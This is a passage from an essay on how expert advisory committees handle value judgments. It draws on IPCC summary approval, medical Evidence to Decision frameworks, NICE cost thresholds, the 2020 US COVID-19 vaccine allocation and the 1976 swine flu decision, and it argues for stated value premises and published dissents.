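A separate section, on international cooperation, lost almost 75% of its text. Stavins, an economist who had led the drafting of that section, described how this happened in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He joined a small group of delegates who had two hours, starting at about eleven at night, to find acceptable wording. Many of the delegates also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations. He thought this gave them an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", since they had to approve a review of research on those same negotiations. One country's objection could hold up everything, so the group cut whatever made any government uncomfortable. The three co-chairs replied in a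 letter, *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process* (2014), that the authors had also agreed to the final text and that the full report was unaffected.

In July the journal *Science* published three articles by contributors to the report. In one, David Victor and two colleagues complained that a few countries can block findings that many scientists consider robust. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) defended government approval, arguing that it gives governments a stake in the summary and distinguishes the IPCC from any other group that writes technical reports. The third, by Edenhofer and Jan Minx, called for a clear division between scientists as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. In a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2014), *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer denied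 that the document had become a summary by policymakers. He added that the IPCC must find a way to present assessments of climate policies in approved summaries or risk becoming less relevant.

In conference slides from that June, Edenhofer, Kowarsch and Flachsland (2014) report that the governments accepted and appreciated the maps of pathways into the future but resisted the analysis of past emissions and past cooperation, which had awkward implications for particular countries. This resistance is a serious difficulty for Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, because its last step requires researchers to judge what governments have already done.

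Approval also biases a map, probably toward leaving findings out. Chris Field, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, told the Associated Press that scientists can add findings to a summary or remove them, while governments can only remove them (*UN climate report balances science and politics*, 2014). If he is right, readers of an approved summary should worry more about missing findings than false ones.

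Grouping countries by income was itself a choice, and another grouping would have made different countries look responsible, so the dispute was not simply science against politics. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how governments negotiate IPCC summaries, reports that authors from 14 countries made up 60% of those who drafted the summaries for the last two full rounds of reports. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third. The approval session gives developing countries a chance to challenge how authors from richer countries have framed the problem. The deleted material remained publicly available in the full report and its technical summary, but governments had made it less prominent, which matters a good deal when most officials read only the short summary.

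### Who chooses the options?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". The invented figures for the Thames Barrier illustrate this. The lower barrier had an expected loss of 22 points and the higher barrier 20. Suppose engineers could also build a low barrier on stronger foundations and raise it later. Building it costs 12 points. Raising it costs another 9, which London pays only if the sea rises by more than 70 cm, and the chance of that is 30%. If the engineers can finish the work in time, the expected loss is 12 + 0.3 × 9 = 14.7 points. If a committee left this option out, the official would choose a worse barrier even if every figure in the report were right.

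A committee can also steer a decision maker by adding options. Listing the higher barrier between doing nothing and evacuating half of London makes it look like the moderate choice.

Choosing the options is therefore a value judgment, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that it can bias an assessment. They want policymakers and other interested groups to help select the options, and the selection to reflect the main political positions in dispute. Pielke, writing in Research Professional News, adds that a body advising on options needs a wider membership than one that answers scientific questions, and will almost certainly need economists and social scientists. SAGE left a lockdown out of its early discussions, and a wider membership might have helped.

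But the people who help choose the options have interests of their own. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that governments approve the outline of each IPCC report before the authors write it, so they can influence what the report covers well before they see a draft. Groups with no organisation to represent them may have no influence. The political theorist Charles Lindblom thought that all analysis serves some constituency. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* uses his work to argue that experts should admit whose interests they serve while still trying to help solve the common problem. This is more candid than claiming to cover every option fairly, but an official would then need several such experts, and someone would have to choose them.

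Leaving an option off the map works like a hidden recommendation when the official might have chosen that option and has no way of knowing that her advisers considered and rejected it. Not every omission does this. No committee could list everything, and a report on the Thames misleads nobody by omitting the option of moving the capital to Birmingham. Advisers can largely prevent hidden recommendations by listing the options they rejected, with a reason for each, though they cannot list an option that nobody thought of. If SAGE had written "we left out a lockdown because we expect the public to reject it", a minister could have questioned the prediction.

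### A minister with a day to decide

Edenhofer and Kowarsch call mapping "an immense and time-consuming effort", and the big environmental assessments take hundreds of researchers several years. A finished map can also be too much to absorb. Six options, three possible sea levels and five kinds of consequence make 90 entries, more than a minister who has to decide by evening will weigh.

Some urgent decisions do not require advisers to map the options. If a tornado is coming and everyone wants to live, a science arbiter can tell the minister what she needs to know. For slower problems, advisers can map the options in advance. Britain will not have to replace the Thames Barrier overnight, so a committee can study the choices beforehand and update its figures in an afternoon when a decision is needed.

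Advisers can also drop a barrier from the list if it costs more than another and does worse in every other respect, because no reasonable set of priorities would favour it. But few options are worse than another in every respect, and any further cuts require a judgment about what matters. Instead of making those cuts, advisers could state which priorities would favour each remaining option, which would turn the map into a set of conditional recommendations.

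The hardest case is an emergency in which people disagree about the goal and nobody has mapped the options. A minister who then receives an unranked list will probably ask her chief adviser what he would do. If he answers, she gets a recommendation after all, but privately, without written reasons or a statement of its value premises.

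## The case for recommendations that state their value premises

An adviser who is going to tell a minister what he would do can put his recommendation in writing, together with the value premises behind it. The minister then gets the recommendation she asked for, and anyone who reads it can see what it depends on. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal worked out rules for doing this while leading a large study of race relations in the United States.

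### Myrdal's rules

Myrdal (1944) argued in *An American Dilemma* that practical conclusions always require value premises as well as factual ones. As a matter of logic, facts about Black children's schools cannot show that anybody ought to improve them without a premise such as that all children should have equal chances. Researchers who say that a reform follows from the facts alone have used such a premise without stating it.

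Researchers make valuations even when they recommend nothing. Myrdal gave the example of measuring real wages, meaning what people's pay will buy. An economist has to decide whether to use hourly or annual pay and which goods count as necessities, and the right choice depends on why she wants to know. Myrdal did not think this made objective research impossible, because he blamed bias on hidden valuations and thought a researcher who had written hers down could watch for their influence. He expected researchers to have a cause and asked them to declare it, whereas Du Bois, who had studied the same subject half a century earlier, wanted them to have none.

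The book's second appendix, part of which Myrdal reprinted in *Value in Social Theory* (1958), contains his conditions for a good value premise. In short, Myrdal wanted researchers to do the following:

- **State it openly.**
- **Make it specific.** "London should be safe" is too vague to decide between two flood barriers. "A yearly flood risk above 1% is unacceptable" is specific enough to use.
- **Treat it as a hypothesis.** No value premise is self-evident and none follows from research, so the researcher has to select it and reason from it with an "if".
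- **Take it from people who hold it.** This keeps the selection from being arbitrary. Researchers should concentrate on values that large groups hold, or small groups with a lot of power, but need not confine themselves to the majority's.
- **Check that it is feasible.** Research can show that a goal is out of reach.
- **Check that the premises fit together.** Where two of them conflict, the researcher should work out a compromise and define it.

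People in a democracy hold incompatible values, so Myrdal thought researchers should ideally use several sets of premises and draw a separate plan from each. Each plan is a conditional recommendation, advice of the form "if you hold this value premise, choose this option". With the invented figures for the Thames, one would read: "If you think a damaging flood is more than about three and a third times as bad as paying for the lower barrier, build the higher one. Otherwise build the lower one." Weber put his advice in the same form, and Betz accepts this form as neutral. Defenders and critics of neutral advice can therefore agree on conditional recommendations, but they disagree when a committee adopts one premise and recommends an option outright.

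Myrdal could not fully follow his own rules. He complained that one person often holds conflicting values, and that people's values are mixed up with false beliefs, so a researcher has to guess what they would want if they knew the facts. He also lacked the resources to work through every important set of values, so he used one, the national ideals of liberty and equality that he called the "American Creed", and tried others at only a few points. He admitted that this made the study one-sided. Myrdal had years and a large staff, while a committee with a month to report will probably manage two or three sets at most. The sets it chooses can then steer the official, just as the choice of options on an option map can.

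### Why openness might help

Myrdal's argument concerns logic and bias. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (Elliott and Resnik, 2014) adds an argument about trust and illustrates it with a dispute over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones.

In 2013, 18 journal editors attacked rules that the European Commission was reportedly drafting. They objected that the Commission would presume that harm seen in animals was relevant to humans, and that no dose was safe. Forty-one scientists signed a reply defending the presumption about animals, under a title stating that science and policy "must not be mixed". An investigation then found that 17 of the 18 editors had ties to regulated industries. One of them answered that discussing those ties would distract from the real issue.

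Both camps in the dispute over safe doses claimed to have the science on their side, but they also disagreed about how much evidence to require before banning a chemical. Regulators who wait for evidence from humans will ban fewer harmless chemicals than those who rely on animal studies, but more people may fall ill before they act. Elliott and Resnik think the dispute would have been clearer if the scientists had said how much evidence they wanted and why.

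Disclosing financial interests would not have been enough. Elliott and Resnik cite research in which male toxicologists saw less risk in chemicals than female toxicologists did, and industry toxicologists saw less than academic ones. Other studies found that financial interests can sway people even when they know about the risk of bias and are trying to be objective. Elliott and Resnik conclude that scientists who claim to be free of values mislead the public about how science works and may lose its trust.

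Experimenters have only begun to test the prediction about trust, but openness has another advantage whatever they find. An official who learns that two groups of scientists want different amounts of evidence can decide how cautious to be. She has no good way to choose between them if each just says it follows the science.

For this purpose, a general declaration of values is nearly useless, because advisers on either side of a dispute could say "We care about public health." Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, describes the ideal as letting others understand how the results would have differed if the scientists had made important judgments differently. Advisers can aim for this by keeping a written record of value premises with the advice, listing the premises they used, where the premises came from and what would change if they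 were different.

### How medical panels separate evidence from judgment

Panels that write health guidelines have done something close to this for years. Many use a form called an Evidence to Decision framework, from the GRADE working group, an international network founded in 2000 to grade medical evidence. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for public health. A technical team summarises the evidence on each question, and the panel records its judgment next to the summary. The panel can also record votes and dissenting views.

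*Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* lists twelve core questions. The table below shows how a panel answered them for one proposal, in an example that Moberg and colleagues adapted from two World Health Organization guidelines. The proposal was for women's groups, usually meeting monthly, in which a trained facilitator helps women identify and tackle problems around pregnancy and birth. The alternative was usual care. The last column shows where a value judgment enters and is not part of the framework.

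| Question | Evidence | Panel's judgment | Value judgment required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem a priority? | About 303,000 maternal deaths and 2.6 million stillbirths in 2015 | Yes | How the problem ranks against others |
| How large are the good effects? | Studies of antenatal visits, births in health facilities, and deaths | Moderate | What counts as "moderate" |
| How large are the bad effects? | No adverse effects identified | Trivial | What counts as a harm |
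| How certain is the evidence of effects? | Quality of the studies | Low | Little, once the panel accepts GRADE's rules for rating studies |
| Do people differ in how they value the outcomes? | No direct evidence, though women value communication and support | No important uncertainty | Little, since this is a factual question about other people's values |
| Does the balance favour the proposal? | The answers on effects, certainty and values | Probably | How much each benefit counts against each harm |
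| How large are the costs? | Facilitators' time, training and supervision | Moderate | What counts as "moderate" |
| How certain is the evidence on costs? | Costs that may vary widely between places | Low | Little |
| Is the proposal cost-effective? | A review of programmes for mothers and newborns | Probably | How much to pay to prevent a death |
| What would it do to health equity? | The largest fall in newborn deaths was among the most disadvantaged | Probably improve it | How much a narrower gap matters |
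| Is it acceptable to those concerned? | Women join readily, and health workers will help if they have the resources | Probably | Whose objections count |
| Is it feasible? | Staff may need training, and services may need reorganising | Probably | Little |

The panel recommended the groups for rural areas with poor access to health services.

The question about values is the easiest to misread. It asks what the people affected want, which a survey could answer, and does not require panel members to disclose their own values. *Evidence-to-decision frameworks*, a review covering environmental health, found that guideline developers still use the phrase "values and preferences" with unclear and shifting meanings. The panel's own values have the most influence on its answers to the questions about balance and cost-effectiveness. Under balance, the framework prompts members to consider attitudes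 to risk and how much less people care about future outcomes. The value premise in the equity question comes from the form's designers. Evidence can show whether a gap will narrow, but the designers decided that every panel should care about it, and a panel that fills in the form adopts that premise, perhaps without noticing.

The form does not require a panel to say how much each answer counted. Moberg and colleagues report that the guideline gave no justification for recommending the women's groups, so even with twelve answers, these experts on the framework had to infer one. They suggest that the balance of effects, the gain in equity and the cost-effectiveness probably swayed the panel. They advise panels to write a justification and, when members disagree, to consider explicitly how much weight each question should carry.

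Under GRADE, a panel makes a "conditional recommendation" when it is less than confident that the good consequences outweigh the bad, and it should then explain which conditions favour the proposal. In the example, the condition was a rural setting, probably because the researchers had done their studies in rural areas. That condition concerns location, so an official could not tell from it whether her values should lead her to a different choice.

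The best evidence that such forms help comes from people who promote them. *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks*, by Meneses‐Echavez, Alonso‐Coello and colleagues (2026), all members of the GRADE working group, cites a comparison of 66 guidelines from 17 countries. Guidelines that used a framework scored higher on every part of two standard quality scales. But organisations that adopt a framework may already be more careful, and clear reporting, which the form practically guarantees, raises scores on scales of this kind. Users value the structure, though some find the form slow to complete and struggle to tell acceptability from feasibility.

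The US vaccine committee uses its own version. Under CDC's *ACIP EtR Users Guide* (2020), a work group fills in the form, and the full committee's decision goes in a separate table at the bottom. In CDC's *ACIP Evidence to Recommendations for Use of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*, the evidence column reports that the vaccine reduced symptomatic illness in a trial of 12- to 15-year-olds. The judgment column lists the benefit as "Large". A parent could accept the trial result but argue that the benefit is not large because few children of that age become seriously ill.

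### NICE puts numbers on its values

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that England's health service should pay for, publishes some of its value premises as numbers. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), counting a year of life in full health as one QALY and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. For two decades NICE normally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000.

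Since 2022 NICE has also given extra weight to severe illness. It multiplies the benefit by 1.7 if patients stand to lose at least 95% of the healthy life they could otherwise expect, or the equivalent of at least 18 healthy years, and by 1.2 for somewhat less severe conditions. NICE would normally reject a drug that costs £40,000 per QALY for a mild condition. If the condition is in the most severe group, the cost falls to £40,000 ÷ 1.7, or about £23,500 per weighted QALY, and the drug passes. Somebody who thinks a year of health is worth the same whoever receives it can see which recommendations to dispute.

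NICE first explained its broader principles in *Social Value Judgements* (2005) and replaced that document with a shorter set in 2020. In developing the principles, NICE drew on a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The principles allowed an advisory committee to consider a patient's age if it affected the benefit or risk of a treatment, but not to treat younger people as more deserving or to deny care because patients had brought an illness on themselves. NICE did not always follow the council. In 2006 most members wanted an exception for patients in immediate danger of death, but NICE declined because the money would come from the care of other patients, who had nobody to plead for them. Both the council's opinion and NICE's reason for rejecting it were public, so critics could dispute either.

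### Whose values?

NICE combined values from the government, the public and its own board. Philosophers disagree about which of these sources advisers may properly use.

Douglas (2009) argues in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* that because governments act on what scientists tell them, scientists bear some responsibility for the results if they are wrong. She thinks science would be too powerful if it had this much authority without that responsibility. On this view, advisers should consider the consequences of error as any conscientious person would. Her example is an air pollutant that may be causing a rise in deaths from respiratory disease. Missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm, so advisers should emphasise the danger.

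In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk replies that this case looks easy only because politics has already produced broad agreement on caution about pollution. Where the science is new, there may be no such agreement, and advisers who think equally hard will reach different answers. Douglas herself would prefer advisers to use the public's values rather than their own.

The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder has developed that preference into a rule. He argues that when scientists need a value premise, they should use the values of the public or its representatives, even if they personally disagree. He doubts that openness about values is enough, because a reader who learns that a finding rests on a value she rejects usually cannot work out what the finding would have been under her own values. If the value has democratic backing, she still has a reason to accept the result,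 much as she accepts a law she voted against. A conditional recommendation partly answers Schroeder's doubt by showing her the result under her own values, if they are among those the advisers tried.

Philip Kitcher thinks raw public opinion is a poor guide because it may reflect ignorance or indifference to other people. He wants advisers to use values that representatives of every point of view would endorse after learning the facts and listening to one another. This standard is attractive, but nobody can hold the full conversation, so an adviser who appeals to its outcome is guessing. Groups like NICE's Citizens Council are a small and imperfect substitute for it.

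Pamuk complains that most such proposals turn scientists into political representatives without defending the change. She exempts the political theorist Mark Brown, who accepts that advisory committees represent people and asks how they could do it well. Brown wants committees to include a range of social perspectives, from both expert and lay members. He thinks a committee's purpose should determine which perspectives it needs.

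Pamuk sees this as circular. A committee on a new technology exists partly to discover whom the technology will affect, so nobody can know in advance who should sit on it. Any committee is also too small to represent a whole society, and one nurse from Leeds cannot represent all nurses or everyone in Leeds. Brown accepts the point about size and suggests that members use their own judgment, but Pamuk observes that this leads back to relying on conscientious experts.

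The official who commissions the advice can also supply the value premise through the committee's mandate. Elliott notes that American and European procedures for assessing industrial chemicals usually lean toward overestimating risk, because those societies treat public health as a priority. When elected officials have set such a priority, an individual toxicologist does not need to defend it, and voters know whom to blame for it. But a mandate to protect health does not specify how many jobs are worth losing to prevent one case of cancer, and a minister may prefer to keep the mandate vague.

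Advisers should take their value premises from the mandate where it supplies them, since the person who chose a premise must answer for it. Where it doesn't, they can use surveys or citizens' panels to find the main values in dispute and make a conditional recommendation for each. They should use their own values only as a last resort, and label them as their own. Myrdal insisted that value premises are only hypotheses, which makes this easier because a committee can work with several without deciding whose are right.

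### The vaccine plan of 2020

In November 2020 the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices was preparing to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines. It expected enough doses for about 20 million people in the first weeks. It was considering four groups for early vaccination: 21 million healthcare personnel, 87 million other essential workers, more than 100 million adults with high-risk medical conditions, and 53 million people aged 65 or over. Many people belonged to more than one group.

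*The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020) announced the committee's values in advance as four principles: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, mitigate health inequities, and promote transparency. McClung and colleagues explained where the principles came from, including earlier plans for rationing and consultations with ethicists, and applied them to each group in a table. The committee's meetings were open, and anyone could comment.

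This was a better statement of values than most committees publish, but it was not enough to rank the groups. Vaccinating older people would prevent many deaths, which counted under the principle about benefits. Essential workers kept society running and could not stay at home, about a quarter of them lived in low-income families, and many belonged to racial and ethnic minorities. McClung and colleagues concluded that all four groups deserved strong consideration. They did not say how many additional deaths, if any, a reduction in inequity would justify, and the choice between workers and older people depended on that. By Myrdal's rules, the premises were stated openly but not specifically enough.

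The committee in effect answered that question without raising it when its first plan put essential workers ahead of older people. By calling the extra deaths "minimal", the committee set them aside and decided on the basis of fairness. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 people would die under one plan and 2% more under another. A modeller might reasonably call 2% minimal, since the uncertainty in the model is probably larger, but it amounts to 4,000 more deaths.

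Critics who counted the expected deaths found another flaw in the plan. According to Pamuk, it would also have led to more deaths among older people of colour, the most vulnerable group. McClung and colleagues had noted that some minority groups had disproportionate death rates among people over 65. The plan was therefore doubtful even by the committee's own standard of fairness. Critics could make this argument because the committee had published its standard and its data.

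The committee revised the plan within weeks. CDC's *Evidence Table for COVID-19 Vaccines Allocation in Phases 1b and 1c* puts people aged 75 or over in the same phase as frontline workers such as grocery staff, postal workers and teachers. It puts people aged 65 to 74 in the next phase, with the remaining essential workers. In modelling done for the committee, this combination of older people and workers was among the strategies that prevented the most deaths. Putting adults with high-risk conditions next would have prevented the most infections. Several states used the published reasoning to set their own priorities.

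In 2020 people disagreed bitterly about whom to protect first, even though nearly everyone wanted the pandemic to end. This seems to count against Myrdal's view that advisers have an easier task in a crisis because people's interests converge on one short-term goal, such as winning a war. The committee could have offered conditional recommendations: "If you want to prevent as many deaths as possible, vaccinate older people next. If you would accept thousands more deaths to protect essential workers sooner, vaccinate them next." Few officials would have wanted to sign the second, and their reluctance might have alerted the committee to the weakness of its plan before the public objected.

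### Values that advisers do not notice

The members who accepted the word "minimal" may have thought they were describing a number rather than making a value judgment. If advisers often fail to recognise such judgments, as Pamuk warns, a record of their value premises will omit the ones that most need attention.

An adviser can make a value judgment without having any value in mind, so introspection may not reveal it. Elliott gives the example of the climate scientist James Hansen, who told the US Congress in 1988 that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Many colleagues were unwilling to go that far on the available evidence. Hansen thought it was time to "stop waffling", while one critic feared that a few cool years would discredit the case for action. Elliott points out that even if none of them had thought about policy, each would have favoured one kind of mistake over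 the other by choosing when to speak.

Using more neutral words does not solve the problem either. Elliott describes an American panel that wrote "hormonally active agents" because it found "endocrine disruptors" too emotional. But regulators still had to decide which chemicals to cover. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted any that interfere with hormones, whereas the World Health Organization counted only those that damage health as a result. Myrdal had warned in 1944 that scientists who replace loaded words with bland ones only hide the value judgment.

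Advisers can find some hidden value premises by testing their advice instead of examining themselves. They can ask what they would have recommended if a flood were twice as bad, or if they had required half as much evidence. If the answer changes, the recommendation depends on a value premise that belongs in the record. This test works only for the judgments they think to vary, and outsiders with other priorities will think of different ones, as the vaccine committee's critics did. Elliott accepts that no scientist can disclose every value judgment, so advisers should not present the record as complete.

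### Openness and false beliefs about science

The philosopher Stephen John objected in 2018 that openness can mislead. Most people cannot check a scientific claim for themselves, so they judge it partly by whether the scientists behave as they think scientists should. But many people wrongly believe that proper scientists follow a fixed method, agree with one another and have no values. When they see how scientists actually work, they conclude that something has gone wrong and reject well-supported claims.

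John's main example is the 2009 release of emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Many readers mistook ordinary professional conversation for fraud, although inquiries later cleared the researchers of dishonesty. By the same reasoning, if a committee admits that its vaccine advice depends partly on a view of fairness, this accurate information may leave some people with less accurate beliefs and lead them to refuse a vaccine that would protect them.

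This is a serious objection, and it is not enough to answer that honesty is good in itself. But Elliott and Resnik argue that scientists keep the false idea of science alive when they insist that their work is free of values, so advisers who hide their value premises help to preserve the misunderstanding that makes candour risky. John could fairly reply that a single committee cannot re-educate the public during an epidemic.

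Advisers who conceal a value judgment must also keep it concealed. In early 2020 senior American health officials told the public that masks did not protect against COVID-19. Pamuk points out that the evidence was uncertain, and that understating the benefit of masks risked more infections, while overstating it risked shortages for health workers. The officials mentioned neither the uncertainty nor the trade-off. In April they reversed their advice, but the new message failed to persuade many people, though President Trump's insistence that masks were voluntary made matters worse. The reversal would have been easier to explain if the officials had said in February that they were keeping scarce masks for hospitals.

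The East Anglia emails also differed from a record of value premises. Strangers read private remarks without any explanation, whereas a record gives readers the judgment, the reason for it and the effect of changing it. One of the inquiries that cleared the researchers faulted them for not having been open enough. John's objection is therefore stronger against publishing every draft and email than against stating a few value premises in plain language. Some readers will still misunderstand those premises, so advisers should test the wording on members of the public before an emergency forces them to use it.

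## The case for published dissent and public scrutiny

Advisers can record only the value premises they notice, and outsiders often notice others. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk concludes that no committee can settle its value judgments alone, no matter how carefully its members are chosen or how hard they reflect. She wants a committee's report to start a public debate in which other scientists, campaigners and the people affected examine the committee's assumptions and bring in values its members lack. Her reasons are mainly democratic, and she does not promise that this debate will lead to better decisions.

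Douglas, in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, gives a reason to expect useful criticism from people without scientific training. Few of them know the evidence well enough to dispute a finding on that ground, but they can legitimately object to the values that went into it. But they usually see only one agreed position, because most committees aim for consensus. They do not learn which alternatives the members considered and dropped, or whether some members gave way instead of reaching the conclusion independently.

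### From published votes to written dissents

The political theorist Alfred Moore proposed in 2017 that committees publish their votes. Readers who see a vote of nine to three can tell that the members disagreed, but not whether the three doubted the data, wanted stronger evidence or feared a different outcome.

Pamuk therefore proposes that the three write a dissenting opinion, as US Supreme Court justices do, explaining where and why they disagree with the body's advice. In court, the majority's ruling still binds the parties, so a dissent matters mostly to people outside the courtroom who may want to change the law. Dissents have become more common over the past century, as Americans have come to see the court's rulings less as fixed principles and more as decisions that a later court may revise. Pamuk thinks people should see scientific advice the same way.

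Under Pamuk's proposal, dissenters would explain and defend an option that the committee rejected, in language that non-experts can follow. They would cover only disagreements that remained at the end. The committee's discussions could stay private so that members can test unpopular ideas and admit weaknesses in their own. Pamuk expects the majority to write more carefully too, knowing that colleagues who understand the weak points could publish them. The proposal works only if the rules allow majority decisions and the members already hold different views.

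Dissenters should also say whether they disagree about the evidence, how much evidence to require, or a value premise. If they disagree about the evidence, they can describe the finding that would change their minds. More research may not help with the other two kinds of disagreement, and the official needs to know that the choice is hers.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* recounts how a French committee of engineers decided in 1801 that it was not qualified to make the final decision the government wanted. It issued conflicting majority and minority opinions instead, which enraged Napoleon. President Gerald Ford, by contrast, asked a room full of scientists for dissent in 1976 and got none.

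### The swine flu decision of 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs Ford's decision from interviews with the people involved. The soldier who died at Fort Dix that February had a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Hardly anyone under 50 had any immunity to it. On March 10 the federal vaccine committee met in Atlanta under David Sencer, director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC).

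Their chapter *Sencer Decides* reports that most members at the meeting privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, although the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not compare figures, which they regarded as personal guesses. Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million bodies without clear need. He asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. According to the minutes, the members agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that somebody should plan how to give it.

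Sencer then wrote a nine-page memo recommending that the whole population, 213 million people, be vaccinated in three months. He presented manufacture and vaccination as one decision with a two-week deadline. Manufacture was urgent because the companies needed fertilised eggs and would soon have slaughtered the roosters, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that vaccination was not urgent.

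Pamuk places Sencer's telephone poll of the members before the memo, but the chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* dates the calls to March 17 and 18, after Sencer had taken the memo to Washington. The members were therefore commenting on a plan already moving through the government. They all assented. Although Ford had not yet decided anything, one member remembered hearing that the White House was insisting on vaccination, and another that Congress would approve only an all-out programme, according to the chapter *Ford Announces*.

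He never heard the members' private estimates of the odds. The table traces estimates of the likelihood of a pandemic from the committee to the public, based on that chapter and the one before it, *Cooper Endorses*.

| Date | Who | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most committee members, privately | 2% to 20% |
| March 13 | Sencer, in his memo | "Strong possibility" |
| March 15 | Health secretary David Mathews, to the budget director | "There will be a major flu epidemic" |
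| By March 22 | Officials, to Ford | Possible, with the probability "unknown" |
| March 24 | Ford, to the public | "A very real possibility" |

On March 24 Ford met a group of scientists in the Cabinet Room, among them Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Nobody had proposed inviting Alexander. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none. He then offered to listen to doubts in private and waited in the Oval Office, but again heard none. He walked to the press room and announced that he was asking Congress for $135 million. Most of the scientists Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed thought the meeting had been staged. One regretted not telling the president to hold off vaccination until the threat was real.

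Vaccination began on October 1. The pandemic never came, and nobody isolated the Fort Dix virus anywhere else, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. By mid-December doctors had reported 54 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including 30 in people who had recently been vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme on December 16. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine, though *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives 45 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases among 45 million.

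### What a written dissent would have changed

Reuel Stallones, who attended the Atlanta meeting, later explained its reasoning with a four-cell table, much like the one for the Thames Barrier. Vaccinating everyone was fine whether or not a pandemic came, and doing nothing was fine if none came. The only bad cell was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. The table shows no downside to vaccination, which makes it the better choice however small the chance of a pandemic, so the members had no reason to argue about the odds.

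Suppose instead that a vaccination campaign does 1 point of harm, counting money, side effects and disruption, that an unchecked pandemic does 10, and that the vaccine works perfectly. Vaccinating everyone is then better than doing nothing only if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. This switch point, where the recommended option changes, lies within the range of the members' private estimates, so a member who thought the chance was 2% and one who thought it was 20% should have given different advice.

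Sencer did state one value premise in his memo, that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary death. But this premise compares lives with money and leaves out harm from the vaccine itself, which was Alexander's concern.

After the Atlanta meeting, Alexander could have written a one-page dissent to go with the memo, advising the government to make the vaccine, store it and start vaccinating if a second outbreak occurred. Mathews and Ford would then have seen that making the vaccine and using it were separate decisions with separate deadlines, and Sencer would have had to answer Alexander's question in writing. Sencer did have an answer, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and he feared that air travellers would spread the virus across the country faster than that. A White House aide, James Cavanaugh, also thought of separating the decisions, but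 dropped the idea after somebody at the health department told him about "jet spread". He might have persisted if he had known that a committee member agreed with him.

Ford might still have chosen mass vaccination. Mathews thought that no government could face voters after ignoring even a 2% or 5% risk of another 1918. A dissent also would not have revealed the low odds unless its author put a number on them, and Sencer was proud of having refused to do so. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still held that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Their position is reasonable, but Ford never heard an expert argue for the alternative.

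### Dissent from outside the committee

Pamuk found no official committee that published a written dissent during the COVID-19 pandemic. The closest thing she found was Independent SAGE, which prominent British scientists set up because they thought the government's official advisers, SAGE, had failed. The group streamed some of its meetings on YouTube and published all its advice, including on lockdowns, school closures and contact tracing. Opposition parties could use its reports to criticise the government and suggest alternatives. Pamuk also credits the group with forcing SAGE to share more of its evidence later in the pandemic, though she does not separate its influence from other pressure for openness.

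Outsiders cannot do everything that a dissenting member can. They have not heard the committee's discussion, so they may miss the argument that decided it. They also appoint themselves, so readers cannot easily tell whether a third of their field agrees with them or only a few colleagues do. But they can object without the committee's permission, which is useful when its members are reluctant to disagree publicly.

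LSE's *Book Review* (2022), a critical review of Pamuk's book *Politics and Expertise*, asks whether institutions of this kind involve the public or only present science to it. Publishing a dissent does not by itself give people a way to reply. The US vaccine committee changed its COVID-19 plan in response to public criticism, partly because it held open meetings and took comments. A committee that meets in private but publishes its dissents would still need a way for the public to respond.

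### Politicians who choose their experts

A minister who dislikes the majority's advice could ignore the eleven members who agree and quote the one who dissents. The comparison with the Supreme Court doesn't address this risk, because a minister can choose to follow the dissent, which the losing party in a lawsuit cannot do.

Pamuk admits that she cannot fully refute this objection without evidence. Evidence is scarce because few committees publish dissents and it is hard to know when a politician follows one in good faith. She replies that people who want scientists to present a united front assume the worst of politicians and the best of scientists. Ministers can be self-serving, but committees can also be wrong, as in 1976. This is a fair criticism of those assumptions, but it rests on argument and a single case, and it does not show that ministers would use dissents honestly. Publishing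 the vote next to the dissent, as Moore suggests, would at least make it obvious when a minister has sided with one member against eleven.

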